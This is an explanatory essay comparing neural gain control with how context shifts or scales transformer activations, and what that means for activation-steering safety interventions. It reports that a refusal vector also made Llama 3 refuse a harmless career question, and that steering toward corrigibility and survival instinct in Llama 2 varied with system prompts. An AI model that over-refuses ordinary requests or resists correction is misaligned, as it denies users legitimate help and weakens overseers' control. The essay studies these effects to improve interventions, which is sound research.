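# Does context scale or shift a language model's computation? Gain control as a model, and what it means for safety interventions

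## What it means for context to add to a computation or to scale it

In neuroscience, gain control refers to changes in how steeply a cell's response rises with its input. This differs from raising or lowering the response by the same amount for every input. The best-known model of gain control, divisive normalization, divides each cell's response by a constant plus the pooled activity of many cells.

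A language model's context is everything in the prompt and earlier output that can influence how it processes the current piece of text. The model can therefore process the same words, such as "Tell me more", differently after a recipe than after a description of a nerve agent. Context might do this by adding a fixed shift to the model's internal activity, or by scaling existing signals up or down. People who build safety interventions have mostly worked as if context adds a fixed shift. Which account is right affects how well a correction tuned on one prompt will work on another.

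### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each. The embedding is the starting value of the token's activation, which passes through a stack of layers. In the larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each activation holds 2,880 numbers and passes through 36 layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), and each block adds its output to the activation. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

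Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP block works on each token separately. Each attention head compares the current token with earlier ones, turns the comparison scores into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of vectors derived from the earlier tokens. Context therefore first affects a token through attention, which adds its output to that token's residual stream. This is a large part of why the additive account seems natural.

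The other parts make it less obvious. Older MLP blocks multiply the activation by a matrix, apply a nonlinear curve and multiply by a second matrix. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) adapted an earlier gating idea to this block. The gated version makes two projections of the activation h and multiplies them together, element by element:

output = (Swish(hW) ⊙ hV) W₂

W, V and W₂ are learned matrices, ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication, and Swish is a smooth curve that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and approaches a straight line for large positive ones. This form, called SwiGLU, has become standard. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

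An RMSNorm before each block divides the activation by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each dimension by a learned scale. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) describes the common Llama-style design, in which a final RMSNorm and a linear map follow the last layer and produce the logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is their log-odds in nats, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

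Interpretability researchers tend to leave normalization and gating out of their simplified descriptions of models. Elhage and colleagues studied small models without MLP blocks and set normalization aside, reasoning that it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also leaves normalization out of its equations and puts the gated MLP in a footnote. This simplification is sensible for tracing which component contributed what, but it is unsuitable here because the two accounts differ over variable scaling.

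### How the fixed shift became the standard intervention

A steering vector is a vector that an experimenter adds to a model's activations as it runs to change its behaviour. Earlier researchers had searched for such vectors by gradient descent. In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues computed them by subtraction instead. They ran GPT-2-XL, whose activations have 1,600 dimensions, on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the activations at the input to one layer. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt. With the love-minus-hate vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a wedding vector at the most effective layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words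 from about 2% to more than 90% on an unrelated prompt.

One pair of prompts makes for a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour (sycophancy, say, or refusal) and once with the letter of its opposite. They averaged the differences into a vector v and added it, times a steering coefficient α, at every token position after the user's prompt:

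h′ = h + αv

Averaging reduces noise, but it also tends to cancel whatever part of the difference varies from question to question. The procedure therefore returns one fixed vector even when the underlying difference is not fixed. If such a vector works, we can conclude that a common component exists and has an effect, but not how much the discarded part mattered.

Adding a fixed vector at constant strength remained common in late 2026. In September, *MetaSteer* (2026) described a single vector, added at a chosen layer and intensity, as the picture that follows from the field's dominant assumption, and in October *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) used constant-strength steering as its reference method. However, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that because the length of the residual-stream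 activation varies a good deal with depth and between model families, one fixed coefficient would be a negligible edit at one site and an overwhelming one at another. It therefore sets the size of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. This is still addition, but the amount added now grows with the length of the activation.

### The question as an equation

The disagreement fits in one line:

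y = g(c) f(x) + b(c)

Here x is the input, such as the last sentence of a prompt, and c is the context before it. f(x) is the response to x in some reference context, the factor g(c) is the gain, and b(c) is the additive shift. The response y might be the activity of one unit, the component of an activation along one direction, or the log-odds between two answers. Context adds if b varies with context while g stays at 1, and it scales if g varies while b stays at zero. It can also do both.

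Engineers have built this equation into networks. In *FiLM* (2017), Perez, Strub and colleagues had one network process a question about an image and produce two numbers for every feature of a second, image-processing network. The second network multiplied the feature by the first number and added the second. *A Retrospective for "FiLM"* calls these numbers the "gain" and "bias". *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), an overview of such methods, points out that if a network joins the context to the input and feeds both to a linear layer, the context can only shift the layer's output. This is because the layer's matrix splits into a part that acts on the input and a part that acts on the context, and the layer adds the two results. The same applies to linear layers in transformers. For context to scale a signal, the network needs a multiplication, or at least a nonlinearity, somewhere.

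In FiLM, a component of the network outputs the gain g and the shift b, so a researcher can read them directly. A language model has no such component, so a researcher has to infer them from its responses to more than one input. If a change of context moves y from 2 to 3 for one input, a gain of 1.5 and a shift of 1 fit equally well. But if a second input gave 4 in the old context, the gain would give 6 in the new one and the shift would give 5.

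### Four hypotheses

An activation has thousands of dimensions, so context can change it in more ways than one gain and one shift can describe. We compare h, the activation that an input produces in the reference context, with the activation that the same input produces in context c.

| Hypothesis | Activation in context c | How the change varies across inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive shift | h + b(c) | The same vector for every input |
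| Shift along one direction, with input-dependent size | h + a(h, c) d | Vectors along one line d, of different lengths |
| Gain on existing signals | g(c) ⊙ h | In proportion to the signal already there; zero where the signal is zero |
| General change that mixes dimensions | M(c) h + b(c) | Differs in direction as well as length |

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) gives evidence for something like a fixed shift. It compares activations for the same stimuli in different contexts, which the model has to infer. When inference succeeded, changing the context moved the activations for different stimuli in more nearly parallel directions, most clearly in the higher layers. The displacements varied from stimulus to stimulus when inference failed. Parallel displacements amount to a fixed shift only if their lengths also match; otherwise, the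 shift varies in size along one direction.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) develops that second possibility into an intervention. The method keeps the steering direction d fixed and computes the coefficient from the current activation h as s·h plus a constant, where s is a learned vector. This can overlap with gain. If s points along d, so that s = kd with d of length one, the edit multiplies the existing component along d by 1 + k and then adds a constant. Along that axis, it is the equation above with both terms active. If s points elsewhere, a different signal controls the size of the shift.

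Researchers also use a plain gain as an intervention. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) replaces selected entries xᵢ of an activation with xᵢ + γᵢxᵢ. The stated reason is that adding a constant ignores how much activations differ between inputs. This edit cannot create a signal where there was none. Researchers impose both kinds of edit on the model, so good results with them are only indirect evidence about what a prompt does.

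*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) gives an example of the general case. It finds that the directions that represent a digit's value often stop working when the next-higher digit changes, and that the old and new directions are related by an approximate rotation within a small shared subspace. A rotation mixes dimensions, so applying a separate gain to each dimension cannot reproduce it.

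The distinction between the last two rows of the table depends partly on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate it and every matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation would turn a set of unequal gains on separate dimensions into a matrix that mixes dimensions. Only a gain that is equal in all directions remains a gain under every such rotation, so a claim about gains in the residual stream has to specify the axes. The hidden units of a gated MLP mostly avoid this problem, because the element-by-element product fixes the axes. The general map also includes the fixed shift and the gain as special cases, so it will always fit the data it was estimated on at least as well as they do.

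### One change, two descriptions

Consider an output with two factors:

y = (1 + c) u

Suppose y = (1 + c)u, where u carries the input and context sets c, which is zero in the reference context. A new context raises c to 0.5. A researcher who records the factor 1 + c sees it rise from 1 to 1.5, whatever u is, and reports an additive shift. A colleague who records y sees it rise from 2 to 3 when u is 2, and from 4 to 6 when u is 4. The slope of y with respect to u has risen from 1 to 1.5, so this colleague reports a gain. Both are right. Someone who recorded the natural logarithm of y would again find an additive shift, of about 0.41 for every positive u.

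Gated MLPs are full of products like this one. In one released model the likeness is nearly literal: the code that brwang, in *custom GEGLU implementation*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asks about takes one half of its inputs through a curve and multiplies it by the other half plus one. In practice a shift in the residual stream usually reaches both factors, because both are projections of the same activation. Leave the curve aside and call the factors p and u. If the shift adds δ to p and ε to u, the product pu becomes

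pu + δu + εp + δε

The second and third terms grow with the input and the last does not, so a plain addition upstream has produced a mixture downstream.

Whether a change is additive or multiplicative depends on where it enters the model, where we measure the response, and what scale we use. For example, a steering vector is additive by construction at the layer where the experimenter adds it, but its effect on the logits may not be additive.

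### Why a correction can fail in another context

Suppose a team picks the steering coefficient that raises the log-odds of refusing dangerous requests by 2 nats on its test prompts. The same coefficient adds only 1 nat in a context that halves the model's response, which may be too little to stop a harmful answer, and 4 nats in a context that doubles it, which may make the model refuse harmless requests as well. Even if the response were constant, one coefficient would not suit every context, because the model is already more likely to refuse in some contexts than in others. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, identify this as a main limitation of contrastive activation addition. In their example from Llama 3 8B, the model refused to help create a botnet with or without the vector, but the full-strength vector also made it refuse a question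 about changing careers. Hsu and colleagues describe the general result of fixed coefficients as "systematic under- or over-steering".

In Panickssery and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 13B Chat, the effect of the same steering vector varied with the system prompt. They measured corrigibility, here a willingness to accept changes to oneself, as the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 questions. The vector raised this probability from 0.57 to 0.83 with no system prompt, but only from 0.53 to 0.59 under a prompt that told the model to do the opposite. The starting points are close, so a difference in baseline is unlikely to explain the smaller gain. Under a prompt that encouraged corrigibility, the probability rose from 0.79 to 0.93, about half the rise with no prompt. But probabilities can't exceed 1, and in log-odds the rise was about 1.3 nats in both cases, against 0.2 under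 the opposing prompt. So the encouraging prompt may not have weakened the vector's effect at all, while the opposing prompt seems to have weakened it on either scale. The log-odds figures are rough, since the log-odds of an average can differ from the average log-odds. The pattern also doesn't hold for every behaviour. For survival instinct, the probability rose by 0.28 both with no system prompt and under the opposing one.

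Panickssery and colleagues found that larger coefficients degraded the quality of open-ended text, so they limited the range. A team therefore cannot simply raise the coefficient until the intervention works in the most resistant context.

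## How neuroscientists model gain and tell it from an additive shift

Neuroscientists have spent decades separating gain from additive shifts, mostly in the visual cortex of monkeys. They show an animal the same stimulus many times while something else changes, such as a second stimulus nearby, the direction of the animal's gaze or what it attends to. They record how many spikes (electrical pulses) a neuron fires per second. In the equation y = g(c) f(x) + b(c), the stimulus is the input x, and whatever else changes is the context c.

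### The normalization equation

Each neuron in the primary visual cortex, or V1, responds to a small part of the visual field, its receptive field, and most strongly to edges or gratings of one orientation. A grating at right angles to that orientation produces no response alone, yet it weakens the response to a preferred grating when the two overlap. Heeger and others developed the normalization model in the early 1990s to explain suppression of this kind, as Reynolds and Heeger recount in *The Normalization Model of Attention* (2009). Carandini and Heeger's later review of the model, the subject of the blog post *normalization as a canonical neural computation* (2012), gives it this general form:

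Rⱼ = γ Dⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ)

- Rⱼ is the response of neuron j.
- Dⱼ is the neuron's driving input, a weighted sum of sensory signals. The weights determine which stimuli excite it.
- n is an exponent that exaggerates the difference between strong and weak inputs. In V1 it averages about 2.
- Σₖ Dₖⁿ is the summed drive of a pool of neurons, many of which respond best to other orientations or positions.
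- σ is a constant that prevents division by zero and sets how much drive a neuron needs before its response levels off.
- γ sets the largest response the neuron can reach.

Suppose γ is 1, n is 2, σ is 0.2, and a preferred grating at 10% contrast supplies a drive of 0.1. The response is 0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.20. Adding an overlapping grating at right angles, at 20% contrast, adds 0.04 to the pool in the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so the response falls to 0.01 / 0.09, or 0.11. If the preferred grating has 80% contrast, the same second grating lowers the response only from 0.94 to 0.89. The second grating has less effect when the first already contributes most of the pool, so neither a fixed subtraction nor a fixed factor describes both cases.

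Neurons in the same pool share a denominator, so a strong stimulus reduces all their responses by the same factor and preserves their proportions. Louie and Glimcher (2019) describe normalization as widely documented across brain regions and senses, and in attention and decision making. A transformer's softmax and RMSNorm have similar denominators.

### Contrast gain and response gain

With those settings and a single grating, the equation becomes

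R = c² / (0.2² + c²)

where c is now contrast, not context. The response climbs steeply at low contrast and flattens near 1. Context can scale this curve in two ways. A change in contrast gain multiplies c before the division, as if the grating had become stronger. A change in response gain multiplies R afterwards. The table compares both with a plain addition.

| Contrast | Original response | Effective contrast doubled | Response multiplied by 1.2 | 0.1 added to response |
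|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

Response gain and addition produce the same response at 20% contrast, so telling them apart requires measurements at other contrasts. Contrast gain produces a third pattern, raising the response by 150% at 10% contrast but by less than 5% at 80%, where the neuron is already near its maximum. Doubling the effective contrast is equivalent to halving σ, and it shifts the curve left on a logarithmic contrast axis without raising its maximum.

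The word "gain" can mislead here. If "gain" means the slope of the response, doubling the effective contrast raises the gain at 10% contrast, from 3.2 to 5.0, but lowers it at 80%, from 0.14 to 0.04. At 80%, the neuron fires slightly more but is less sensitive to further changes in contrast.

### Gain fields

A well-known case of scaling by context comes from the parietal cortex, which takes part in guiding movements. In 1985 Andersen, Essick and Siegel had monkeys look at different points while a stimulus fell on the same part of the retina. The size of many neurons' responses changed with the direction of gaze, but their receptive fields stayed in the same place on the retina. The response was roughly a product:

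response = f(position on the retina) × g(eye position)

Neuroscientists call g a gain field. Such products are useful because a weighted sum of them over many neurons with different gain fields can give an object's position relative to the animal's head, which neither factor can give alone.

Three years later Zipser and Andersen trained a small artificial network to compute an object's position relative to the head from its position on the retina and the position of the eyes. Its hidden units developed gain fields like those in the monkeys, although each unit only summed its inputs and passed the total through a curve. In 1996 Salinas and Abbott showed that a population of model neurons could also give nearly multiplicative responses when visual and eye-position signals were added together, if the neurons had strong connections with one another.

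So a multiplicative response does not show that anything in the circuit multiplies. The extreme case is an exponential curve, where adding s to the input u gives

exp(u + s) = exp(s) × exp(u)

The addition has become a pure gain. Real neurons have gentler curves, but above threshold many curve upwards over part of their range, where an added input changes a strong response more than a weak one.

### The slope-and-intercept test

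To separate gain from shift, an experimenter measures a neuron's responses to many stimuli in two states, A and B, and plots each response in state B against the response to the same stimulus in state A. If context scales and adds, the points fall on a straight line:

response in B = g × (response in A) + s

The slope g is the gain and the intercept s is the shift. A pure shift gives a line parallel to the diagonal, while a pure gain gives a line through the origin that is steeper or shallower than the diagonal. If the points do not fall on a line, gain and shift do not describe them adequately, even together.

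McAdams and Maunsell ran this test on attention in *Effects of Attention on Orientation-Tuning Functions of Single Neurons* (1999). They recorded from neurons in V4, an area further along the visual pathway than V1, in two rhesus monkeys. A striped patch lay inside the neuron's receptive field and a coloured patch outside it. In one block of trials the monkey had to compare the orientations of two successive striped patches, and in another the colours of two successive coloured patches. The images were the same in both tasks, so any difference in the neuron's response had to come from the animal's state. They tested twelve orientations, each at least eight times in each task.

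Among the 197 V4 neurons whose responses fitted a bell-shaped tuning curve in both states, attention raised the height of the curve by a median of 26% but did not systematically change its width. One neuron's curve, for example, rose from 40 to 57 spikes per second. In V1 the median rise was 8%, though McAdams and Maunsell could not rule out that small differences in eye position caused it.

A taller curve of the same width is consistent with gain but does not prove it, so they averaged the responses of all 262 V4 neurons and plotted the attended response against the unattended one for each orientation. The fitted line had a slope of 1.32, with a correlation of 1.00. It met the diagonal at the neurons' undriven activity, their firing rate before any stimulus appeared, rather than at the origin.

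That crossing point matters for reading the intercept. Call the undriven rate r₀. If attention scales only what the stimulus adds to this rate, then

response in B = r₀ + g × (response in A − r₀) = g × (response in A) + (1 − g) r₀

The intercept is (1 − g) r₀, where g is the gain and r₀ is the undriven rate. For a neuron with a gain of 1.32 and the median undriven rate of 3.6 spikes per second that McAdams and Maunsell measured, it would be about −1.2 spikes per second. Someone who mistook that intercept for a shift would conclude that attention subtracts activity, when it had only scaled the stimulus-driven part of the response. The test therefore needs a measured baseline. It also helps to check whether the baseline changes with attention. Here the median undriven rate was 3.6 in both states, but McAdams and Maunsell note that Luck and colleagues had found a rise of about 3 spikes per second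 in V4 with a different task, so the absence of an additive component does not hold for V4 in general.

Fitting nearly flat tuning curves can make attention appear to narrow tuning when it doesn't. Another 42 neurons had acceptable tuning curves only in the attended state. Their fitted curves were 51% narrower on average with attention, but a fitting program can return almost any width for a nearly flat curve. The experimenters then averaged the responses of the 65 neurons that failed the criterion in one or both states, fitted curves to the averages, and found that attention more than doubled the height and left the width about the same.

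Treue and Martinez-Trujillo reached a similar conclusion in the same year in area MT, where neurons respond to the direction of motion. They measured the responses of 131 neurons to dots moving in twelve directions. Moving the monkey's attention from a patch outside the receptive field to one inside it raised the tuning curve by about 10% without narrowing it. When attention stayed outside the receptive field and only the attended direction changed, responses were about 13% larger for the neuron's preferred direction than for the opposite one. Changing both the location and the direction made a difference of about 25%. With two patches inside the receptive field, switching attention between them changed the curve's height by about 60%, again without narrowing it.

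Under the feature-similarity gain model, attention raises a neuron's gain when the attended feature matches the one the neuron responds to and lowers it when they differ. The gain factor therefore varies across neurons, so a single neuron's tuning curve can scale by a constant factor while the pattern of activity across the population changes shape.

Noise in the responses on the horizontal axis flattens the fitted line. If the variance of that noise is a tenth of the true variance between stimuli, an ordinary regression estimates a gain of 1.32 as 1.20 and raises the intercept, which looks like a small additive shift. Repeating each stimulus and averaging the responses reduces this error.

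The choice of stimuli matters more. Suppose context doubles the effective contrast and an experimenter varies contrast. From the equation above, the new response R′ depends on the old one by

R′ = 4R / (1 + 3R)

which is a curve, with a slope of 4 near zero and 0.25 near the top. An experimenter who tested only 20% and 80% contrast would draw a line with a slope of 0.42 and an intercept of 0.59, and might conclude that context added a large constant and reduced the gain. If instead the experimenter keeps contrast fixed and varies orientation, every point on the tuning curve grows by the same factor, and the slope is 2.5 at 10% contrast or 1.05 at 80%. Scaled orientation curves, like those in V4, therefore cannot distinguish contrast gain from response gain.

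### Why attention experiments disagreed

When experimenters did vary contrast, they got conflicting results. Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone (2000) recorded from V4 and found that attention raised responses mainly at low and intermediate contrasts, as contrast gain would. Williford and Maunsell (2006) found that attention raised responses in the same area by about 80% at low contrast and about 20% at high contrast, which fits neither pure contrast gain nor multiplication by a constant factor.

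Reynolds and Heeger proposed that one mechanism lay behind both. In their model attention multiplies each neuron's drive before normalization:

R = A E / (S + σ)

E is the drive from the stimulus. A is a factor greater than 1 for neurons that match the attended place or feature, and 1 for the others. S is the average of A E over the pool. The exponent is 1 here, and a firing threshold follows the division. Attention changes A E, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its effect depends on how much of the pool it reaches.

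Take a small stimulus and broad attention with a factor a. Almost everything in the pool comes from the stimulus, and attention multiplies all of it:

R = a c / (a c + σ) = c / (c + σ/a)

This is pure contrast gain. Now let the stimulus be large and attention narrow. The stimulus's surroundings add suppression βc, with β between 0 and 1, which attention does not reach:

R = a c / (a c + β c + σ)

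At high contrast σ becomes negligible and the response approaches a / (a + β), which still grows with a. For the large stimulus, with a = 2, σ = 0.2 and β = 0.8, attention multiplies the response by 1.58 at 10% contrast and by 1.34 at 80%. For the small stimulus the factors are 1.50 and 1.11. The effect is closer to response gain for the large stimulus, but the factor still falls from 2 at the lowest contrasts towards 1.29 at the highest.

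The stimuli in the two V4 studies differed as the model requires. Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone used small bars in large receptive fields, while Williford and Maunsell used stimuli that filled the receptive fields. Reynolds and Heeger also suggest that attention was more narrowly focused in the later study because the monkeys had to plan an accurate eye movement to the target. This is a guess, since neither study measured how widely attention spread. Reynolds and Heeger also adjusted the model's settings, including some baseline activity, until its curves looked similar to the data, rather than formally fitting it. The two results are therefore compatible under the model, but a flexible model with an unmeasured attention field could accommodate many results.

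The model's predictions for new experiments are better evidence. In an experiment by Martinez-Trujillo and Treue, two patches of dots moved in opposite directions inside an MT neuron's receptive field. The non-preferred patch stayed at the same contrast while the preferred one varied, and attending to the non-preferred patch mainly changed contrast gain. In the model, this happens because attention adds a constant to the denominator. But if both patches change contrast together, the model predicts mainly response gain when attention moves from one to the other. Lee and Maunsell recorded from MT with two patches of equal contrast and found that response gain explained the effect significantly better than contrast gain, according to *A Unifying Mechanistic Model of Selective Attention in Spiking Neurons* (2014). In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues tested people while varying the size of the stimulus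 and the spread of attention, and performance changed between the two forms of gain as the model predicted.

The model also covers cases where tuning curves narrow. Martinez-Trujillo and Treue reported in 2004 that attending to a direction of motion sharpened tuning across the population. In the model, attending to a place multiplies all directions equally, which scales the curve, while attending to a direction multiplies some directions more than others. This would bend the slope-and-intercept plot, even though every step in the mechanism is a multiplication or a division.

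### Additive and mixed effects

Some attention effects look like an additive shift rather than gain. Thiele, Pooresmaeili and colleagues (2009) measured how attention changed the responses of V1 neurons to stimuli of different contrasts, and an additive model described their data best. Attention added about the same amount to the response at every contrast high enough for the stimulus to be visible. They suggest that higher areas send V1 a constant signal that depends mostly on the task.

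Earlier human brain imaging had suggested an additive shift. Buracas and Boynton (2007) used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, and found that attention raised the signal in V1, V2, V3 and MT by an amount that did not depend greatly on contrast. For V1, an additive model fitted better than either gain model. They called this surprising, given the recordings from single neurons.

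However, an imaging signal pools many neurons, and pooling can produce an additive shift that no single neuron shows. *Differing effects of attention in single-units and populations* (2014) put numbers from imaging experiments into Reynolds and Heeger's model, with attention spread over an area about 1.4 times as wide as the stimulus's effect. Some model neurons showed a change like contrast gain and others showed one like response gain, but their summed response rose by a roughly constant amount. Pooling could therefore explain the imaging results without any additive signal, though it is a less natural explanation for Thiele and colleagues' data, which came from electrodes.

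The form of attention's effect can also differ between neurons in one area. In *Laminar compartmentalization of attention modulation in area V4* (2023), Wang, Nandy and Jadi found that attention mostly boosted responses to low contrasts in the probable excitatory neurons of the upper layers, while in the deep layers it scaled responses by the same factor at every contrast. The effect can also depend on which stimulus property the experimenter varies. In *Attention enhances stimulus representations in macaque visual cortex* (2016), Daliri, Kozyrev and Treue varied how many dots moved coherently and found that attention multiplied MT responses by the same factor at every level of coherence.

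Responses also vary from one presentation to the next when the stimulus and the task stay the same. Lin and colleagues (2015) modelled this variation in recordings of many visual neurons at once. They used one gain that scaled every neuron's response to the stimulus and one offset that affected neurons to different degrees:

response of neuron i on trial t = g(t) fᵢ(stimulus) + hᵢ a(t)

The whole population shares g(t) and a(t), which fluctuate over time, while hᵢ is neuron i's fixed sensitivity. The two factors accounted for much of the shared variability, and their relative size could change during a recording. Arandia-Romero and colleagues (2016) sorted neurons in monkey visual cortex by how their tuning curves changed when the surrounding population became more active. The neurons lay on a continuum, and those with stronger multiplicative effects tended to have weaker additive ones. When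 population activity rose, the multiplicative neurons carried more information about the stimulus and the additive neurons carried less, so the total hardly changed.

Units in data like these behave differently from one another, so it is safer to fit a slope and an intercept for each unit and look at how both are distributed than to ask whether the population as a whole adds or scales.

### How background input changes the gain of one neuron

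Normalization describes a computation that several mechanisms could carry out. Chance, Abbott and Reyes (2002) showed how a single neuron's gain can change without a multiplying part. They recorded from neurons in slices of rat cortex and injected current that imitated a constant barrage of excitatory and inhibitory signals from other cells. The excitation and inhibition were balanced so that they had little effect on the average voltage. They then injected a separate driving current and measured how the firing rate rose with it.

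A stronger barrage made this curve shallower, close to dividing the firing rate by a constant. The explanation has two parts:

1. More open channels in the cell membrane let more current leak out. The neuron then needs more drive to fire at the same rate, which moves the curve to the right. This alone is roughly a subtraction.
2. The barrage also makes the voltage fluctuate more. Fluctuations sometimes push the neuron over its threshold when the average drive would not, so firing rises at weak drives, and the slope falls.

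The extra firing from the noise offsets the subtraction at weak drives but not at stronger ones. Together the two effects come close to a division, which neither produces alone.

The effect of noise depends on how close the neuron is to its threshold. *normalization as a canonical neural computation* mentions a mechanism that works in the opposite direction, in which a fall in spontaneous activity makes the voltage fluctuate less and cross the threshold less often, so the gain goes down. The same post lists a joint increase in excitation and inhibition as another possible cause of normalization, and says synaptic fatigue could explain only some aspects of it. A measured gain change is therefore weak evidence about which mechanism caused it.

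### Selecting an input without turning it up

Context can also determine which of two signals controls a choice. The brain could do this by weakening the irrelevant signal before it reaches the region that makes the decision. Mante and colleagues (2013) looked for this weakening in monkeys that watched a cloud of coloured, moving dots. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, so the same display could require different answers.

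The irrelevant signal was not filtered out. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex showed motion and colour signals in both contexts, along much the same directions of population activity, and the signal that the monkey had to ignore was still strong. To find out how the circuit could ignore it, they trained an artificial recurrent network on the same task and analysed its dynamics. The network stored its accumulating decision along a line of nearly stable states. A brief input i pushed the activity away from this line, and as the activity relaxed back, it ended up further along by an amount

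s · i

where s, the selection vector, depends on the network's internal connections and its current state. An input has no lasting effect if it is at right angles to s.

Suppose a motion signal is (1, 0) and a colour signal is (0, 1). If s is (1, 0) in the motion context and (0, 1) in the colour context, motion has an effect of 1 on the choice in the first context and 0 in the second. This looks like a large change in gain, although the motion signal stays the same size. In the trained network, the context cue was only an added input, but it changed how the network responded to motion and colour by moving the activity to a region where the dynamics, and therefore s, were different.

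Pagan and colleagues later worked out what else could produce the same behaviour. If Δ marks the difference between two contexts and a bar marks the average over them, then

Δ(s · i) = Δs · ī + s̄ · Δi

The first term is a change in the selection vector, as in Mante and colleagues' network. The second is a change in the input, which has one part along the line that stores the decision and another that reaches that line only through the dynamics. In rats trained to judge either the location or the pitch of a train of clicks, the mixture of these mechanisms differed between individuals, though all of them did the task well. Good performance in both contexts therefore doesn't reveal which mechanism an individual uses. The general matrix in the earlier table of hypotheses can describe such changes in direction, but separate gains on recorded neurons cannot.

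### Adding and scaling in an artificial vision network

*How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance* (Lindsay and Miller, 2018) compares multiplicative and additive forms of attention in an artificial network to see which works better. An experimenter cannot swap one for the other in an animal. The network is VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers and was trained to classify photographs. Each convolutional layer contains feature maps, which are grids of units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. Lindsay and Miller replaced the network's final layer with a separate classifier for each of 20 kinds of object, which reported whether that kind was present.

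The test images were hard for these classifiers. Some were two photographs overlaid, and others were four photographs in a grid. Without attention, the classifiers were right 64.4% of the time on the overlaid images and 55.6% on the grids. Guessing would give 50% on either type.

For each feature map they computed a tuning value f, its average response to the attended category minus its average over all categories, divided by the standard deviation. They then compared two ways of applying it:

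scaling: x = (1 + βf) × max(0, I)

adding: x = max(0, I + μβf)

I is the input to a unit, β is the strength of attention, and μ is the layer's typical activity, which gives the addition a sensible size. Unlike scaling, adding can switch on a silent unit. Each version had two forms. One only strengthened feature maps with positive tuning values, and the other also weakened those with negative values.

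Scaling in both directions generally worked best. Applied at the last convolutional layer, it raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on the overlaid images and by 22.8 on the grids. These are best-case figures, because Lindsay and Miller chose the best strength for each category and layer. As β rose, the classifiers found more of the objects that were present but also reported more that were absent, and beyond some strength overall accuracy fell. Applying attention at all layers at once was no better than applying it at one chosen layer.

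They also compared scaling with a simpler additive change, which shifted the classifier's threshold for reporting an object. Scaling the last convolutional layer gave a better trade-off between correct detections and false alarms. This result is useful to anyone considering correcting a model only at its output, although the two changes differed in where they were applied as well as in form.

Scaling inside the network could still have much the same effect as changing the threshold at the output. In a task with gratings, Lindsay and Miller separated sensitivity (how well the classifier distinguishes images with and without the target) from criterion (how much evidence it needs before reporting a target). Attention to a place raised sensitivity more than attention to an orientation did, but attention to an orientation lowered the criterion more, because it moved the representation of every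 image towards the attended orientation.

*Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures* (2025) applies learned gains in a model of hearing and reproduces many features of how people pick out one voice among several, including where they fail. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (2026) reports a vision model that reproduces contrast gain from attention. These results show that gain is sufficient for such behaviour, but not that an ordinary network will use gain without having it built in. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (2020) calls multiplicative scaling effective in both brains and artificial networks, but cautions that many effects of attention in the brain make sense mainly as ways to get a signal through noisy, spiking neurons, which most artificial networks do not have.

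In another experiment with VGG-16, Lindsay and Miller changed activity at one layer and recorded it at later ones. When they scaled feature maps according to tuning, the pattern predicted by the feature-similarity gain model was clear at the layer they changed and faded at later layers. They also chose scaling factors by backpropagation to improve the classifier's accuracy. The resulting changes did not look much like feature-similarity gain at the layer where they applied the factors, but they did by the final layer. An experimenter recording only from the final layer would have seen what looked like attention matched to each unit's tuning, even though the intervention had followed a different rule several layers earlier.

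## Attention as input-dependent gain

Each attention head in a transformer divides by a pool, much as the normalization equation does. The head projects the current token's activation to a query vector q, and projects the activation of every token so far, including the current one, to a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, write out the standard steps:

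sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

Aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

output = Σⱼ Aⱼ vⱼ

Here sⱼ is the score (or logit) of token j, d is the number of dimensions in a key, and Aⱼ is the attention weight. The middle line is the softmax.

### The softmax beside the normalization equation

*Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the softmax as a special case of divisive normalization, in which the drive passes through an exponential before the division. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) notes that the brain's version raises the drive to a power instead. This difference is partly a matter of labels, since calling exp(sⱼ) the drive makes the exponent 1, but the other differences between softmax and the brain's version are harder to remove.

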